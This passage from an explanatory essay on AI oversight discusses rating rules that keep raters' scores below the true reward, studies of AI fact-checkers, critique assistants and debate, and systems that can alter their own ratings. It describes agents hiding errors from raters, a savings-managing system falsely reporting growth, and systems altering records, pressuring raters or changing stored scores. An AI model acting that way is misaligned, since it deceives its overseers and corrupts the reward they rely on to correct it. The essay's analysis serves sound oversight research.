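Developers can also change the rules so that a rater's mistakes mostly lower the score, for example by giving credit only for claims the rater has verified. Suppose a medical answer makes ten claims worth 0.1 each, and the rater confirms six, refutes one and has no time for the other three. The rating is 0.6, while the true reward is between 0.6 and 0.9. That rating is a lower bound if the checks are sound and unverified claims can't do harm. If an unverified claim could do harm, the rater has to score it as if it does.

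In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a strict rule of this kind to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They counted a sentence as inaccurate if raters found it unsupported or disputed, if the raters' votes were tied, or if raters thought it needed no source. The last condition can mark down harmless text. Individual raters agreed with the reference labels only 75.1% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so it can't show that the ratings erred low.

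*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports false rejections and false acceptances separately for an AI grader that checks whether a review has found the specific flaw in a claim. Of 100 reviews, the grader rejected 5 of the 44 that a person credited, or 11%, and accepted none of the 56 that the person didn't. The paper calls its scores conservative lower bounds, but finding no false acceptances in 56 reviews only shows, with 95% confidence, that the false acceptance rate is below about 5%.

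Asking for verification doesn't ensure that it happens. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI reviewers found only a small fraction of the errors that researchers had planted in papers. A one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

A stricter rule assigns the worst possible value to anything the rater couldn't observe, the same way we fill in missing ratings. In the software example, the rater treats every log that doesn't mention CUDA as a hidden failure and rates it −5. The rating then never exceeds the true reward, and the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. But stopping after installing the drivers also gets −5 instead of 1, so when the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, the agent still attempts it and loses 3.5 in true value. If the log recorded that the agent had stopped, the rater could give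 stopping its true value, which would remove this loss.

Both rules also encourage systems to do work that raters can check easily. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a package installs silently unless the agent asks for a long log that the user doesn't want. A sceptical rater gives little credit for silence, so the agent produces the log to prove the installation worked. For the clinic, the equivalent would be answers that are full of easily confirmed facts but leave out sound advice about unusual cases.

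### Assistants that point out flaws

Raters can verify more if an AI assistant looks for flaws first. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviewers of scientific papers. The most thorough AI system found 64% of the critical flaws, and the human reviewers found 31%. If the system and a human reviewer missed flaws independently, together they would still miss about a quarter of the critical ones, so their combined ratings wouldn't be a lower bound on the true reward. AI assistants also invent flaws. The share of invented flaws ranged from 3.6% for the most thorough system to 16.2% for another, though all the invented flaws were minor.

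Raters must also use the assistant's help well. Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. When raters saw its search results and selected evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. When they also saw the verdict and reasoning, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing verdicts and confidence along with the rest of the output reduced their overall accuracy.

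*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when people saw an AI model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but did not improve significantly when it was wrong. Splitting tasks into smaller questions helped with reading and fact-finding but not at all with detecting deception.

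Raters may be misled less often when two AI systems debate than when one advises them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of cases after a debate between two AI systems, compared with 22.9% after advice from one. But in Jain and colleagues' experiment, a single round of debate neither helped nor harmed.

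Developers who want a lower bound could let raters reduce a score after reading the assistant's objections but never raise it. Even wrong or misleading objections then can't increase the amount by which a rating overstates the true reward. However, good work loses score whenever a rater believes an invented flaw, and the assistant can't raise the score of an underrated answer by correctly defending it.

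### When the system can change the rating

All these rules assume that the system influences the rating only through the quality of its work and what the rater sees of it. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that report their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely tells the owner that they are growing. A system might also be able to alter the records raters use, pressure the rater or change the stored score.

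When a system can alter its own ratings, a rating can be at its maximum whatever the true reward is, even if the rater is careful. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the system alters the ratings on a share t of its outputs, and the other ratings never exceed the true reward. Then the average true reward is at least the average rating minus t, by the earlier bound for a proxy that sometimes overstates. But training on these ratings tends to increase t, because the altered ratings are the highest, and at t = 1 the lower bound is zero.

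Developers can't estimate t from the ratings, because a successful alteration looks like good work. They need evidence the system can't alter, such as the bank's own record of the savings account, and a rater who compares that record with a random sample of the stored scores.
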